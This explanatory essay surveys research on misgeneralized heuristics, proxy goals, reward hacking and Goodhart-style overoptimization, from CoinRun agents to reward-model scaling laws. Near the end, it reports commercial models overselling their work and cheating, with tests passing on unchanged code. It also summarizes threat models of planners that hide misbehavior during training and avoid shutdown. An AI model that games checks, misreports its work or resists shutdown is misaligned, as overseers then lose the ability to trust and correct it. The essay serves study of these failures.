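# Harm from shallow misgeneralized heuristics: optimization strength, scale and correlation

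## What a misgeneralized heuristic is, and why its danger is disputed

To train a machine learning system, engineers choose a score, such as points in a game or the share of questions answered correctly, and an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the system to raise that score. Nobody writes the rules the system ends up following, and usually nobody can read them off afterwards. The engineers see that the system does well in the situations it trained on and infer that it will do well in others. Sometimes it doesn't, and one reason is that the system learned a rule of thumb that happened to fit the training material.

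A heuristic is a learned rule that maps situations to actions without comparing possible plans. In search, or planning, a system instead generates candidate actions or plans at run time, scores them and chooses the best. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguished the two by what happens inside a system. A designer searched through possible shapes to find a bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle, but the cap itself does no searching. Similarly, evolution selected the rules by which plants grow, and plants simply follow them. Hubinger and colleagues thought many neural networks of the time were probably similar. Developers spent far more computation on training a model than on running it, so most of the optimizing happened in training and left behind "a network of highly-tuned heuristics".

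A heuristic misgeneralizes when it gives good results in training and bad ones on new inputs. Such a heuristic involves no scheming, and researchers disagree about whether that makes it safe to treat its failures as ordinary malfunctions.

### How a proxy gets in

A proxy is a measurable or learnable stand-in for what the designers want. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes in general terms how training can leave a proxy in a system. A learning procedure picks one function from a huge family based on how well it scores on the training data. Several functions may score equally well there but behave differently elsewhere. Which one the procedure picks depends partly on chance, such as the random starting values, and partly on inductive biases, which are built-in tendencies of the network and the procedure to favor some solutions over others.

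Hubinger and colleagues gave a toy example in which an agent is rewarded for reaching a door, and every door in the training mazes is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same reward in every training maze. The two goals would earn different rewards only in a maze with a blue door or a red object that isn't a door, and training contains neither.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) tested the idea experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Their main environment was CoinRun, an arcade-style game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts on the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for touching a coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to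 a wall. After training, the researchers moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still got through the levels competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end.

"Run to the end of the level" is a guess about what the agent had learned, and other guesses fit the same behavior, for instance "go to the big wall". So Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right. The network also had a second part, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come, and the critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall. Two parts of one system had settled on two different proxies, and the coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates at all. (The agent was not perfectly blind to the coin. It missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy to which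 coins are invisible would have.)

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agent go for it far more often, and more randomization helped further. But this works only if someone has thought of moving the coin. Shah and colleagues point out that real training data contain countless features that never vary, such as the absence of a pandemic or a major world war, and nobody can list them all beforehand. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a partial solution. Instead of maximizing average reward, it trains the agent to minimize regret, the gap between what it earned and what it could have earned, on the levels where that gap is largest. This gives more weight to rare levels where pursuing the proxy does not achieve the goal. In small grid worlds this made agents more robust, though the available methods did not always find the minimax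 regret policy.

The keys-and-chests experiment, which Langosco and colleagues based on a suggestion by Matthew Barnett, shows another kind of proxy. An agent moves through a maze with keys and chests. It earns a reward for each chest it opens, which uses up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were the bottleneck and collecting them was nearly always worthwhile. At test time there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to gather every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, where the game displays the inventory.

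In CoinRun, the proxy and the goal coincided perfectly during training. In the keys-and-chests task they didn't quite, since a key is only a means to opening a chest, but the agent still learned the proxy. Langosco and colleagues suggest that "get keys" was easier to learn because the agent encountered keys more often than it opened chests. They
name two preconditions for this kind of failure. Training must be varied enough to build robust skills, and some proxy must track the goal in training but diverge from it later. They say almost every real-world problem meets both, though this doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn the proxy.

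### Three questions for sorting a failure

Failures on new inputs can have causes other than a misgeneralized heuristic, and some failures that look like misgeneralization have nothing to do with new inputs. Asking three questions in order sorts most cases.

1. Was the training signal right? If the signal itself rewards the wrong thing, the failure is misspecification, and the system errs even on familiar inputs.
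2. Did skill survive the change of inputs? If the system loses its skills on new inputs and acts incompetently, the failure is capability misgeneralization.
3. Toward what did the system use its skill? If it keeps its skills on new inputs but uses them toward something other than the intended goal, although the training signal was correct, the failure is goal misgeneralization.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a well-known case of misspecification. Human supervisors watched a simulated claw through a camera and rewarded it for grasping a ball. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it looked as if it were grasping. This counts as misspecification because the supervisors rewarded the wrong behavior by mistake, on ordinary inputs.

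One agent shows both of the other failures. Shah and colleagues describe a simulated world where an agent must visit colored spheres in an order that changes from episode to episode. The agent gains reward for a correct sphere and loses it for a wrong one. In training, a partner bot that knew the order often led the way, and the agent learned to follow it. When the experimenters flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. The signal it relied on had been right, but it could no longer navigate. When they instead left the view alone and replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a bad order, the agent still navigated skillfully around obstacles, but it followed the partner and collected repeated penalties, even though its inputs included the running reward.

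Langosco and colleagues mention a useful way to distinguish exploiting a misspecified signal from misgeneralizing a goal. A system that exploits a misspecified signal still scores highly on that signal, whereas one that has misgeneralized its goal scores poorly on it. The claw would have kept scoring highly, so it is a case of misspecification.

The check requires knowing what the signal was, which can be hard for deployed systems. InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, once gave detailed advice on how to rob a grocery store. Shah and colleagues conjecture that the tuning contained few harmful questions, so "give an informative answer" fitted the feedback as well as the intended goal did, which would make this goal misgeneralization. But OpenAI had told its labelers to put helpfulness first during training. They may therefore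 have rewarded such answers, in which case the failure would be misspecification. One of the model's developers guessed that the labels on such questions were noisy. Shah and colleagues leave the case open, which seems right.

A bad score doesn't prove that a model lacks the skill being tested. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) showed this with a small language model in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They first taught the model to imitate two invented characters, one who answers multiple-choice questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, and one who does the reverse. Then they applied reinforcement learning on A questions only, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on the same questions labeled B fell from 40% to zero. The model could still answer the questions, but training had selected the character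 who refuses those labeled B. The researchers planted this failure, so the result doesn't show how often such failures arise on their own.

Shah and colleagues therefore count a system as capable of a task if a little further tuning would bring the skill out. Langosco and colleagues propose a statistical criterion that compares two probabilities for the system's path through an environment, $\tau$. The first, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, is the path's average probability across systems that pursue some reward, and the second, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, is its average probability across fixed rules for reacting to inputs. By this criterion, a system has misgeneralized its goal if its reward is low and on average $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. In a small grid world, the computed probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for a policy that reliably walked to where the target used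 to be, and about 0.07 for one that got stuck. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the computation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

"Goal" here describes behavior. Neither definition requires the system to represent a goal internally or to want anything, and a heuristic can satisfy both. The word does imply some consistency, and there is now decent evidence for that. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach particular colored shapes in mazes, some on one target and some on two in succession. They then offered each agent pairs of objects in 276 new settings. Training had not required the agents to rank objects they had never been rewarded for. Yet when each agent's preference for each object was reduced to a single number, fitted on some of the pairs, those numbers predicted which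 object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Agents trained on two targets were still attracted to features of the first after training had moved on to the second.

Which feature an agent learns to follow is harder to predict. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape generally mattered more than color. But in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained on yellow lines chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

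### Why researchers fear the competent failure more

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, usually rank goal misgeneralization as the worse of the two failures on new inputs. Langosco and colleagues reason that a system without skill can only cause accidents, whereas a skillful one can use what it knows to reach "arbitrarily bad states". For example, the sphere-visiting agent usually earned 0 or 1 when it wandered at random or did nothing, but a large negative total when it followed the anti-expert. In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019), Barnett favored the term "malign generalization" for such outcomes, defined as results so bad that one would rather the system had failed completely.

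Greater skill can turn a harmless error into a harmful one. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grow back more slowly the fewer remain. At first the agent was clumsy and the forest stayed full. As it improved, it felled nearly everything, and its reward collapsed for a long stretch before it learned to chop fewer trees. In runs where a bare forest could not regrow, its reward never recovered. Ngo and colleagues consider a system that plans using a model of how the world works and a learned estimate of what is desirable. Improving the world model should reduce incompetence, but they warn that if the estimate is skewed, the same improvement makes the system better at getting the wrong thing.

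Still, the ranking is itself a rule of thumb, because the harm from a wrong goal depends a good deal on what the system's skills let it affect. Shah and colleagues also report a case in which Gopher, a large language model, had seen only algebra examples where it needed to ask the user for two unknown values. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and then answered correctly. This is goal misgeneralization, but its only effect is that the user has to answer an unnecessary question. An incompetent controller in a chemical plant is much more dangerous.

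It is also unclear how much AI failure is consistent enough to count as pursuing a goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave several language models the same tasks repeatedly and split the error into bias squared, which reflects errors that recur in the same way, and variance, which reflects scatter. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of error that came from variance, and Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong aim. This is evidence against the view that an AI would pursue a mistaken goal through a long and difficult project. It is much weaker evidence against the danger of misgeneralized heuristics, because organizations hand over short, easy, repetitive decisions to machines in bulk. On easy questions, in the one model family tracked for this, larger models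 made fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors was systematic.

### The argument, and the view it opposes

These pieces fit together into an argument that a misgeneralized heuristic could do serious harm.

1. Training often leaves shallow proxies in systems.
2. A shallow proxy can steer behavior consistently without any planning.
3. The harm from a wrong proxy grows with the number of times people use the system, with the powers they grant it, with the degree to which its copies err together, and with coupling, the links by which one system's output changes what other systems, or the same system later, receive as input.
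4. Today's systems already have much of all four.

Serious harm therefore does not require strong optimization. The strength of optimization is how far a process pushes outcomes toward the top of some score, compared with chance.

The first premise is solid as a claim about what can happen and weak as a claim about frequency. Shah and colleagues say themselves that they designed many of their examples to fail, so the examples tell us little about how likely the failure is in practice. For the second, Barnett's account of the key-collecting agent is the simplest support. A plain network could produce that behavior with a rule like "follow the wall until a key is in sight, then move toward it", and an observer would swear that it was maximizing keys. (Whether rules of this sort could ever carry a system far enough to be dangerous is a matter of long dispute.)

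The third premise combines four distinct factors. A widely used system repeats its error many times, and a more powerful one makes the error larger. When systems share errors, one cannot be relied on to catch another's failure, and when they are coupled, one failure can cause the next. Shah and colleagues sketch how shared errors and coupling might combine. In their scenario, a feature of the world that never varied in training changes, and a few systems fail. Those failures push the world further from what the other systems were trained on, and more of them fail.

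On the fourth point, some 700 million people were using leading AI systems in early 2026, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of that year's International AI Safety Report. Hägele and colleagues list critical software, bail amounts and the choice of stories in news feeds as already depending on AI. Feeds that rank posts by predicted engagement are probably the closest to a natural experiment, since they reach enormous numbers of people. But usage figures establish only the first of the four factors, and the extent of power, shared error and coupling needs separate evidence.

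Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. People may notice the growing harm and switch the system off or retrain it before the harm becomes serious. The argument also requires that serious harm occur before people correct the system.

The rival view holds that danger comes mainly from strong optimization, and its defenders can accept most of the premises. Hubinger and colleagues worried about systems that search for whatever scores highest on a wrong objective, because such a search may find extreme actions far from anything the designers had in mind. Ngo and colleagues describe how a system that plans toward broad goals could come to gather resources, hide its misbehavior during training and avoid shutdown, because these actions would be useful whatever its goals were. A heuristic does these things only if training happened to reward them. In a comment on Barnett's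 *Malign generalization without internal search* (2020), Hubinger wrote that capabilities robust enough to pose serious risk require optimization, though he said he was "pretty uncertain" about this.

The same priorities show in how laboratories divide up the work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, identifies four areas of severe risk (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks) and develops technical approaches to the first two. A bad heuristic in a widely used product could fall under misalignment, mistakes or structural risks, depending on who classifies it.

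A commenter on Barnett's earlier post illustrated the opposing intuition with a prison that has five layers of security, each 90% reliable. A prisoner who would walk out through an open door but never plans an escape has a 99.999% chance of staying inside, because all five layers would have to fail by coincidence. A prisoner who spends even one hour a day planning will find a way to make all five fail at once. On this view, a system that plans even occasionally is dangerous, and how it behaves the rest of the time hardly matters. However, the 99.999% figure assumes that the layers fail independently. If all five locks shared a manufacturing flaw, the first prisoner could get out without planning.

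## Whether planning and strong optimization are needed for a wrong proxy to do harm

To argue that an agent can be dangerous without planning, Barnett described what he called a "switch-case" agent, named after a programming construct that runs one of several blocks of code depending on the value of a variable. The agent repeatedly observes its surroundings, sorts the situation into one of a fixed list of cases, and carries out the actions listed for that case. It never generates or compares alternatives.

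His example is a craft landing on the moon. Two flags mark each landing pad, but in training every pad also happens to be red, and the agent learns rules about red ground. If the red is to the left, it fires the left thruster at 45% and the right at 50%. If the red is to the right, it does the reverse, and if the red is directly below, it fires both at 35%. Above a moon with a red crater and a blue pad, the same rules steer the craft neatly into the crater. (Barnett conceded that "catastrophically" is a strong word for a safe landing in the wrong place, and suggested picturing a vehicle that drives into the crater instead.)

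The agent found the red ground without error, so it was not mistaken about where the pad is. Better information would not fix the failure, because sharper sensors would only make the agent hit the crater more precisely.

Language models can learn rules of this kind too. In an experiment from *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), a model was trained on a biased dataset in which the correct answer was always in position A. Although the labels were right, the model learned to choose position A, and its behavior also shifted on data it had never trained on.

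### Barnett and Hubinger on what the agent lacks

A rule about thrusters isn't dangerous, so Barnett imagined a far larger agent with the same outer loop. This agent's cases call complex subroutines, such as proving a theorem or computing the fastest route to Paris, and some of these search through many possibilities. Hubinger replied that this is just "optimization where the objective is determined by a switch statement", which his account of learned optimizers already covers. He also tied serious risk to optimization in this reply.

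Barnett replied with the example of a person who follows the instruction to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. One can always invent a function that such a person maximizes, but it explains no more than the instruction does. Similarly, one could describe a calculator as maximizing the probability of giving the outputs it gives. Barnett thought the choice of description mattered in practice, because a tool that inspects a network for the objective behind its search would miss a fault in the switch. Hubinger was less worried because he thought people could read a fixed list of cases fairly easily. He thought the hard problem would be an objective that keeps changing in response to the system's own optimization.

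Barnett conceded an important point by letting the subroutines search, because the large agent is competent largely because parts of it plan. Barnett can still claim that the fault lies in the rule that sets the goal for the search. When a route planner computes the fastest way to the wrong address, the planner works perfectly, and the error is in the rule that picked the address. So Hubinger can be right that serious capability requires search somewhere, while a shallow rule decides what the search is for.

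Hubinger's objection is harder to answer for agents that do no search. One commenter asked why humans evolved to plan if bundles of heuristics work equally well, and heuristics probably don't work as well on unfamiliar problems. However, the objection assumes that a system's power to do harm must come from its own abilities. A simple rule can also get that power from a bank or hospital that uses it to make decisions about thousands of people.

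It is also hard to tell whether a system plans. Ngo and colleagues point out that a network with no separate planning component could still learn to represent outcomes, predictions and plans internally. They consider it an open question how much existing networks do this.

### Pushing toward an outcome without taking every chance

There is a wide middle ground between reflexes and thorough planning. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) uses the term "pseudo-agents" for machines in this middle ground, which push toward particular goals without being utility maximizers. A utility maximizer, at one extreme, always does whatever it expects to score highest on one fixed scale of value, so it has a reason to control anything that gives it influence over the outcome. Exact maximization is computationally intractable, so every physical system that pursues goals, including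 humans, is a pseudo-agent to some degree.

Grace illustrates the range with a thermostat. A slightly better one has a cleverer heating algorithm, and an even better one also controls the windows. A system far along the scale funds research, influences the culture and builds a mining empire, all to keep one room at 68 degrees. "Weak pseudo-agents" are systems that make some outcome much more likely while behaving even less like maximizers than people do. Grace imagines one made from a huge number of reflexes such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". It might reliably tidy a house or run a social media account, but it would not look for new ways to tidy the house, and nothing in it would push it to become more consistent.

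Markets may favor such systems. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules over staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. Similarly, customers who cannot state their wishes exactly have reason to avoid a machine that pursues those wishes to extremes. Grace expects buyers to choose a moderate degree of agency, though probably more than is good for society, because some of the side effects fall on other people.

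Grace offered this as a reason to doubt that advanced AI will be disastrous, and it is a good argument against some of the possible disasters. A system that tidies a house using a bundle of reflexes, for example, will not resist being switched off. But the argument is much weaker against harm from wrong proxies. A weak pseudo-agent pushes consistently toward its outcome in the circumstances it was built for, which are also where people use it most. If that outcome is slightly wrong, the system consistently pushes toward the wrong thing in those circumstances.

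### What stronger selection does to a flawed score

The case for worrying about optimization strength is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a process chooses among several options by a score $U$ that measures their true value $V$ with some error $E$:

$$U = V + E$$

Let $V$ and $E$ be independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Picking an option at random gives an average true value of 0. Picking the highest-scoring of 100 options is stronger optimization, and picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 is stronger still.

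The sum of two such variables has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score is about 3.5. Since $V$ and $E$ vary equally, each contributes half of this on average, so the winner's true value is about 1.8 and the rest of its score is measurement error.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. When both parts are normal, the share of the winning score that is real equals

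$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

If the error had a standard deviation of 2, the share would be one fifth. The best of 100 would then score about 5.6 and be worth about 1.1.

The winner turns out worse than its score suggested, but choosing it leaves nobody worse off. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose terms that separate disappointment from harm. Their baseline is the value people would get if nobody deployed the system, and only results below it count as detrimental. A detrimental result is more catastrophic the further it falls from the baseline toward the value of a world unrelated to human preferences. A robot knocking over a vase is a result only slightly below the baseline. In the normal example, even very strong selection never lowers the average result below that of random choice.

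The result changes if the errors have a different distribution. Suppose that for one option in a hundred, the error has a standard deviation of 100 instead of 1.

| Number of options | Winning score, ordinary errors | True value, ordinary errors | True value, 1% with huge errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | below 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | below 0.05 |

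Among ten options there is usually no huge error, and selection works almost as before. Among 1,000 options there are about ten huge errors, and at least one of them almost certainly raises a score by far more than any true value could. The option with that score wins because of its error, and its true value is on average barely better than that of an option picked at random. Selecting from 1,000 options therefore loses nearly all the gain from selecting among ten.

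Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. (The errors in the table do not quite meet this definition, but they behave much the same way over any realistic number of options.) Suppose that $V$ and $E$ are independent, that $E$ is heavy-tailed in a slightly stricter sense, and that the tail of $V$ is sufficiently lighter. Then, as the threshold $t$ for an acceptable score rises,

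$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V \mid V+E\geq t]=\mathbb{E}[V]$$

In the limit, selecting on the score does no better than not selecting. If the error's tails are lighter than any exponential and $V$ has no upper limit, the true value instead grows without bound.

The difference comes from how a very high sum is most likely to arise. Under a normal distribution, fewer than one in a hundred of the values above four standard deviations also exceed five, so one enormous error is much rarer than a moderately large error combined with a moderately large true value. With heavy tails, the single enormous error is more likely.

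"Catastrophic" is arguably too strong a word here. A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the blog post that grew into the paper, objected that doing no better than the starting point is not a catastrophe. The reply was that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", a standard term for a network losing one skill while it learns another, and that under independence the result cannot be worse than no selection. Another reader doubted the independence assumption. A smile is usually a good sign that a person is happy, but in a world filled with smiling dummies it would not indicate happiness. A process that seeks out smiles might well create that world, so the error would grow in the situations the process favors.

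The evidence on actual errors is mildly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, networks trained to predict how people would rate a text. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed, though one model's scores for random text were ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues add that heavy tails are common in the real world, so later sources of reward may have them.

### When raising the score uses up everything else

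Selecting for a proxy makes people worse off than before only if the proxy competes with something they value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this competition. In the model, people care about several attributes of the world and want more of each. Resources are limited, so once they are fully used, more of one attribute means less of another. Designers give a machine a proxy that includes only some of these attributes, and the machine maximizes the proxy.

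Their illustration is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only the first two. Suppose the feed starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement quality and 7 each for diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. As the machine shifts resources toward the proxy, the total first rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. If the machine continues until diversity and well-being are at zero, revenue and engagement quality reach about 7.1 each. The proxy has then risen from 2 to about 14, while the total has fallen to about 14, below its starting value of 16.

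Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the process converges, every attribute missing from the proxy reaches its minimum. They also gave a condition under which the loss is unlimited, meaning that total value eventually falls below any given level, provided that the omitted attributes can sink far enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy exactly when the achievable states above any given level of value form a closed and bounded set.

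These strong conclusions depend on a strong assumption. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* objected that the model rules out improvements that make nothing else worse, even though such improvements are common in life. The objection is fair for a process that still has slack, but it loses force as strong optimization pushes the process toward the limit of what the resources allow.

A proxy can also be disastrous because it rewards a stepping stone on the way to the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyzes a proxy that adds a small reward of this kind. In its main example, reaching the goal gives a large reward, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state that gives none. Staying at the stepping stone lets the agent collect the small proxy reward continuously, which yields more on average. So it stays there forever, although the true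 reward there is negative. The key-collecting agent of Langosco and colleagues, which gathered keys it had no use for, made a milder version of the same error.

Experiments on language models show a rise and fall like the one in the feed example. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human raters, called its scores "gold", and trained smaller proxy models on 90,000 comparisons it had judged. They then optimized against a proxy, either by generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score or by reinforcement learning. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues noted that independent, normally distributed errors could not explain the fall, because the gold score would keep rising if the proxy's errors were of that kind.

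They measured strength by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the optimized model's distribution of answers has moved from the original one. For choosing the best of $n$ answers it equals $\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$, which is about 3.6 for 100 answers and 10 for 60,000. With $d$ as the square root of this divergence, the gold score under best-of-$n$ selection followed

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

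where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy model. The formula puts the peak at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and the return to the starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. Anyone who optimizes beyond that point would have done better to leave the model alone. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to selection from up to 1,000 answers and then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

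Two of their findings suggest that danger does not depend simply on optimization strength. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point than best-of-$n$ selection did for the same gain, so KL divergence cannot be used to compare different methods, and a tiny but well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal. A model with 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, also did not overoptimize more than one with 1.2 billion, and both peaked at almost the same divergence. In this setting, the quality of the proxy and the amount of optimization mattered more than the ability of the model being optimized.

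*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied newer methods that tune a model directly on human preferences, without training a separate reward model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), these methods also degrade in a similar way when they move the model far enough. For methods that do use a separate reward model, the survey reports that retraining it on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before.

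Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the possible gain over the original system is at most about

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ln(pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among answers, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons in the data, and $p$ is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given question. Their experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model fitted this pattern closely. Because of the logarithm, increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million raises the ceiling by only about 40%. Once $K$ exceeds what the data support, further optimization brings no gain and risks the decline that Gao and colleagues saw. By this account, the safe amount of optimization depends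 on how much the developers know about what people want.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the most direct mathematical support for the rival view that danger comes mainly from strong optimization. It studies objectives that score only outcomes, not how the system brings them about. Under the paper's conditions, a sufficiently capable system that pursues almost any fixed objective of this kind causes a catastrophe, unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about their preferences. Random or simple behavior is safe, and limiting capability by the right amount gives good results. The paper's example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. If the agent acts at random, it will almost never produce a change that anyone accepts, let alone one that blacks out a region.

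This does not show that heuristics are safe, because the harmless system in the proof is "uninformed", meaning its behavior carries no information about the environment or about what people want. The standard example is an untrained network, such as one that makes a humanoid robot fall over and lie there. A system with a misgeneralized heuristic has learned a great deal about its environment, and can write code that passes review or pilot a craft precisely into a crater. Also, the grid is safe from random changes partly because somebody reviews them. If the operator let the agent install its changes without review, even clumsy ones could cause outages.

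### Where the optimizing happens

The Goodhart results depend on strong optimization of a proxy, but that optimization doesn't have to happen inside the deployed system. It can happen in at least three places: in a single decision, in the training process, and in the organization that tests and selects versions.

PlaNet, an agent that Ngo and colleagues use as an illustration, optimizes every time it chooses an action. It considers many possible sequences of actions, predicts how each would turn out with one learned model, estimates the reward with another, and uses the estimates to refine its choice. When the reward estimate is skewed, this type of planner gets better at the wrong thing, so Ngo and colleagues conclude that measures that normally help a system generalize may be useless or harmful here. A heuristic is more limited than such a planner. The red-seeking lander can apply its rules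 only to red ground that it comes across, but a planner with the same skewed goal and a good enough model of the world might find a way to paint the moon red.

When training does the optimizing, it selects among whole ways of behaving, and the model then follows the winner as a fixed rule. Barzdukas and colleagues analyzed a simplified case in which a model is a mixture of several fixed policies and training adjusts only how often it follows each. They proved that the model's use of any policy that gets less reward than the best one shrinks toward zero. If several policies tie for best, any that starts out more common than another keeps increasing its lead. "Land between the flags" and "land on red" tie in the lander's training, so if "land on red" started out slightly more common, more training of the same kind would widen its lead, regardless of which one the designers wanted.

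Organizations optimize when they compare versions of a product and keep the one with the better figures. Feed companies do this with A/B tests, which show different versions to different groups of users. AI companies also choose among training processes according to how the resulting models behave in use. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a 2026 essay from Redwood Research, calls this "outer-loop selection" and warns that it favors models that still exploit flaws in their training but no longer show it after release.

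Where the optimization happens affects what people can notice in time. If a planner finds an extreme action during use, people may not notice until it takes that action. A rule produced by training can be tested before release, but only in situations that somebody thinks of. Selection by an organization is slower and involves people who could see the damage, but it draws on real-world results, which training in a simulator does not. A ranking formula that looks at most one step ahead can therefore end up far along the path that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe if a company spends years keeping whichever version raised revenue. Calling such a feed a mere heuristic describes each ranking decision accurately but leaves out the years of selection that shaped the formula.

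Harm of the Goodhart kind requires strong optimization somewhere, but it doesn't require the deployed system to plan. Some other harm requires neither strong optimization nor planning. A health care screening system in use in 2019 estimated how sick patients were by predicting what their care would cost. Less money went to Black patients because they had unequal access to care, so the system rated them as less sick than white patients, even when they had more chronic illnesses. The system did not plan, and nothing suggests that anyone strongly optimized the proxy. The harm arose because a health care provider relied on a proxy that was wrong from the start for an entire group of people.

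### What has gone wrong in practice

Hadshar (2023) reports that case in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* and classifies it as specification gaming, a failure caused by misspecification. Hadshar found no evidence of real-world harm from goal misgeneralization. The review's examples of goal misgeneralization were all demonstrations, often with crude differences between training and test. Observers also couldn't show what goal, if any, a system had learned, because they could see only its behavior.

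Hadshar also explained why harmful cases might be rare. Outside the laboratory, a wrong goal often looks like incompetence. One system for detecting skin cancer learned to treat a ruler in the photograph as a sign of a malignant tumor, because the malignant tumors in its training pictures tended to appear next to rulers. A doctor would just consider it bad at diagnosis, even though it was good at finding rulers. Developers are unlikely to deploy a system like that once they notice the problem.

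This is a good argument about heuristics that fail often and visibly, but it is much weaker for those that fail in one case in ten thousand, or only in conditions that nobody tested. The absence of recorded harm also depends partly on how failures are classified. The health care system and a misgeneralized heuristic could make the same mistakes about the same patients, and they would be classified differently only because of the history of the training signal.

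Since 2023, researchers have found models generalizing wrong lessons in ways that are harder to dismiss as incompetence. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes work in which further training on a narrow subject, such as harmful advice, made language models behave badly across many unrelated subjects. The paper treats this "emergent misalignment" as related to goal misgeneralization. But these are deliberate experiments, and they provide little evidence of how often such failures cause harm elsewhere.

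The Redwood Research essay draws on everyday work with commercial models, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Its author found that on hard tasks whose results are difficult to check, the models oversold their work, played down problems, stopped early and sometimes cheated. Asked to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks, Opus 4.5 wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they checked had changed. When the author asked directly whether it had converted the program, the model said it had not.

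The essay calls the pattern "apparent-success-seeking" and attributes most of it to a "kludge of motivations that perform well in training" rather than a single coherent goal. On this description, the models resemble Grace's weak pseudo-agents, with many habits that together make the work look finished. The author suspects the cause is mostly misspecification, because graders in training probably rewarded work that only looked good, but also thinks that habits learned in settings that rewarded them may carry over to ordinary use. The essay draws on one researcher's experience with unusually difficult and autonomous tasks, and it gives about a 70% chance that the specific problems will shrink greatly within a year.

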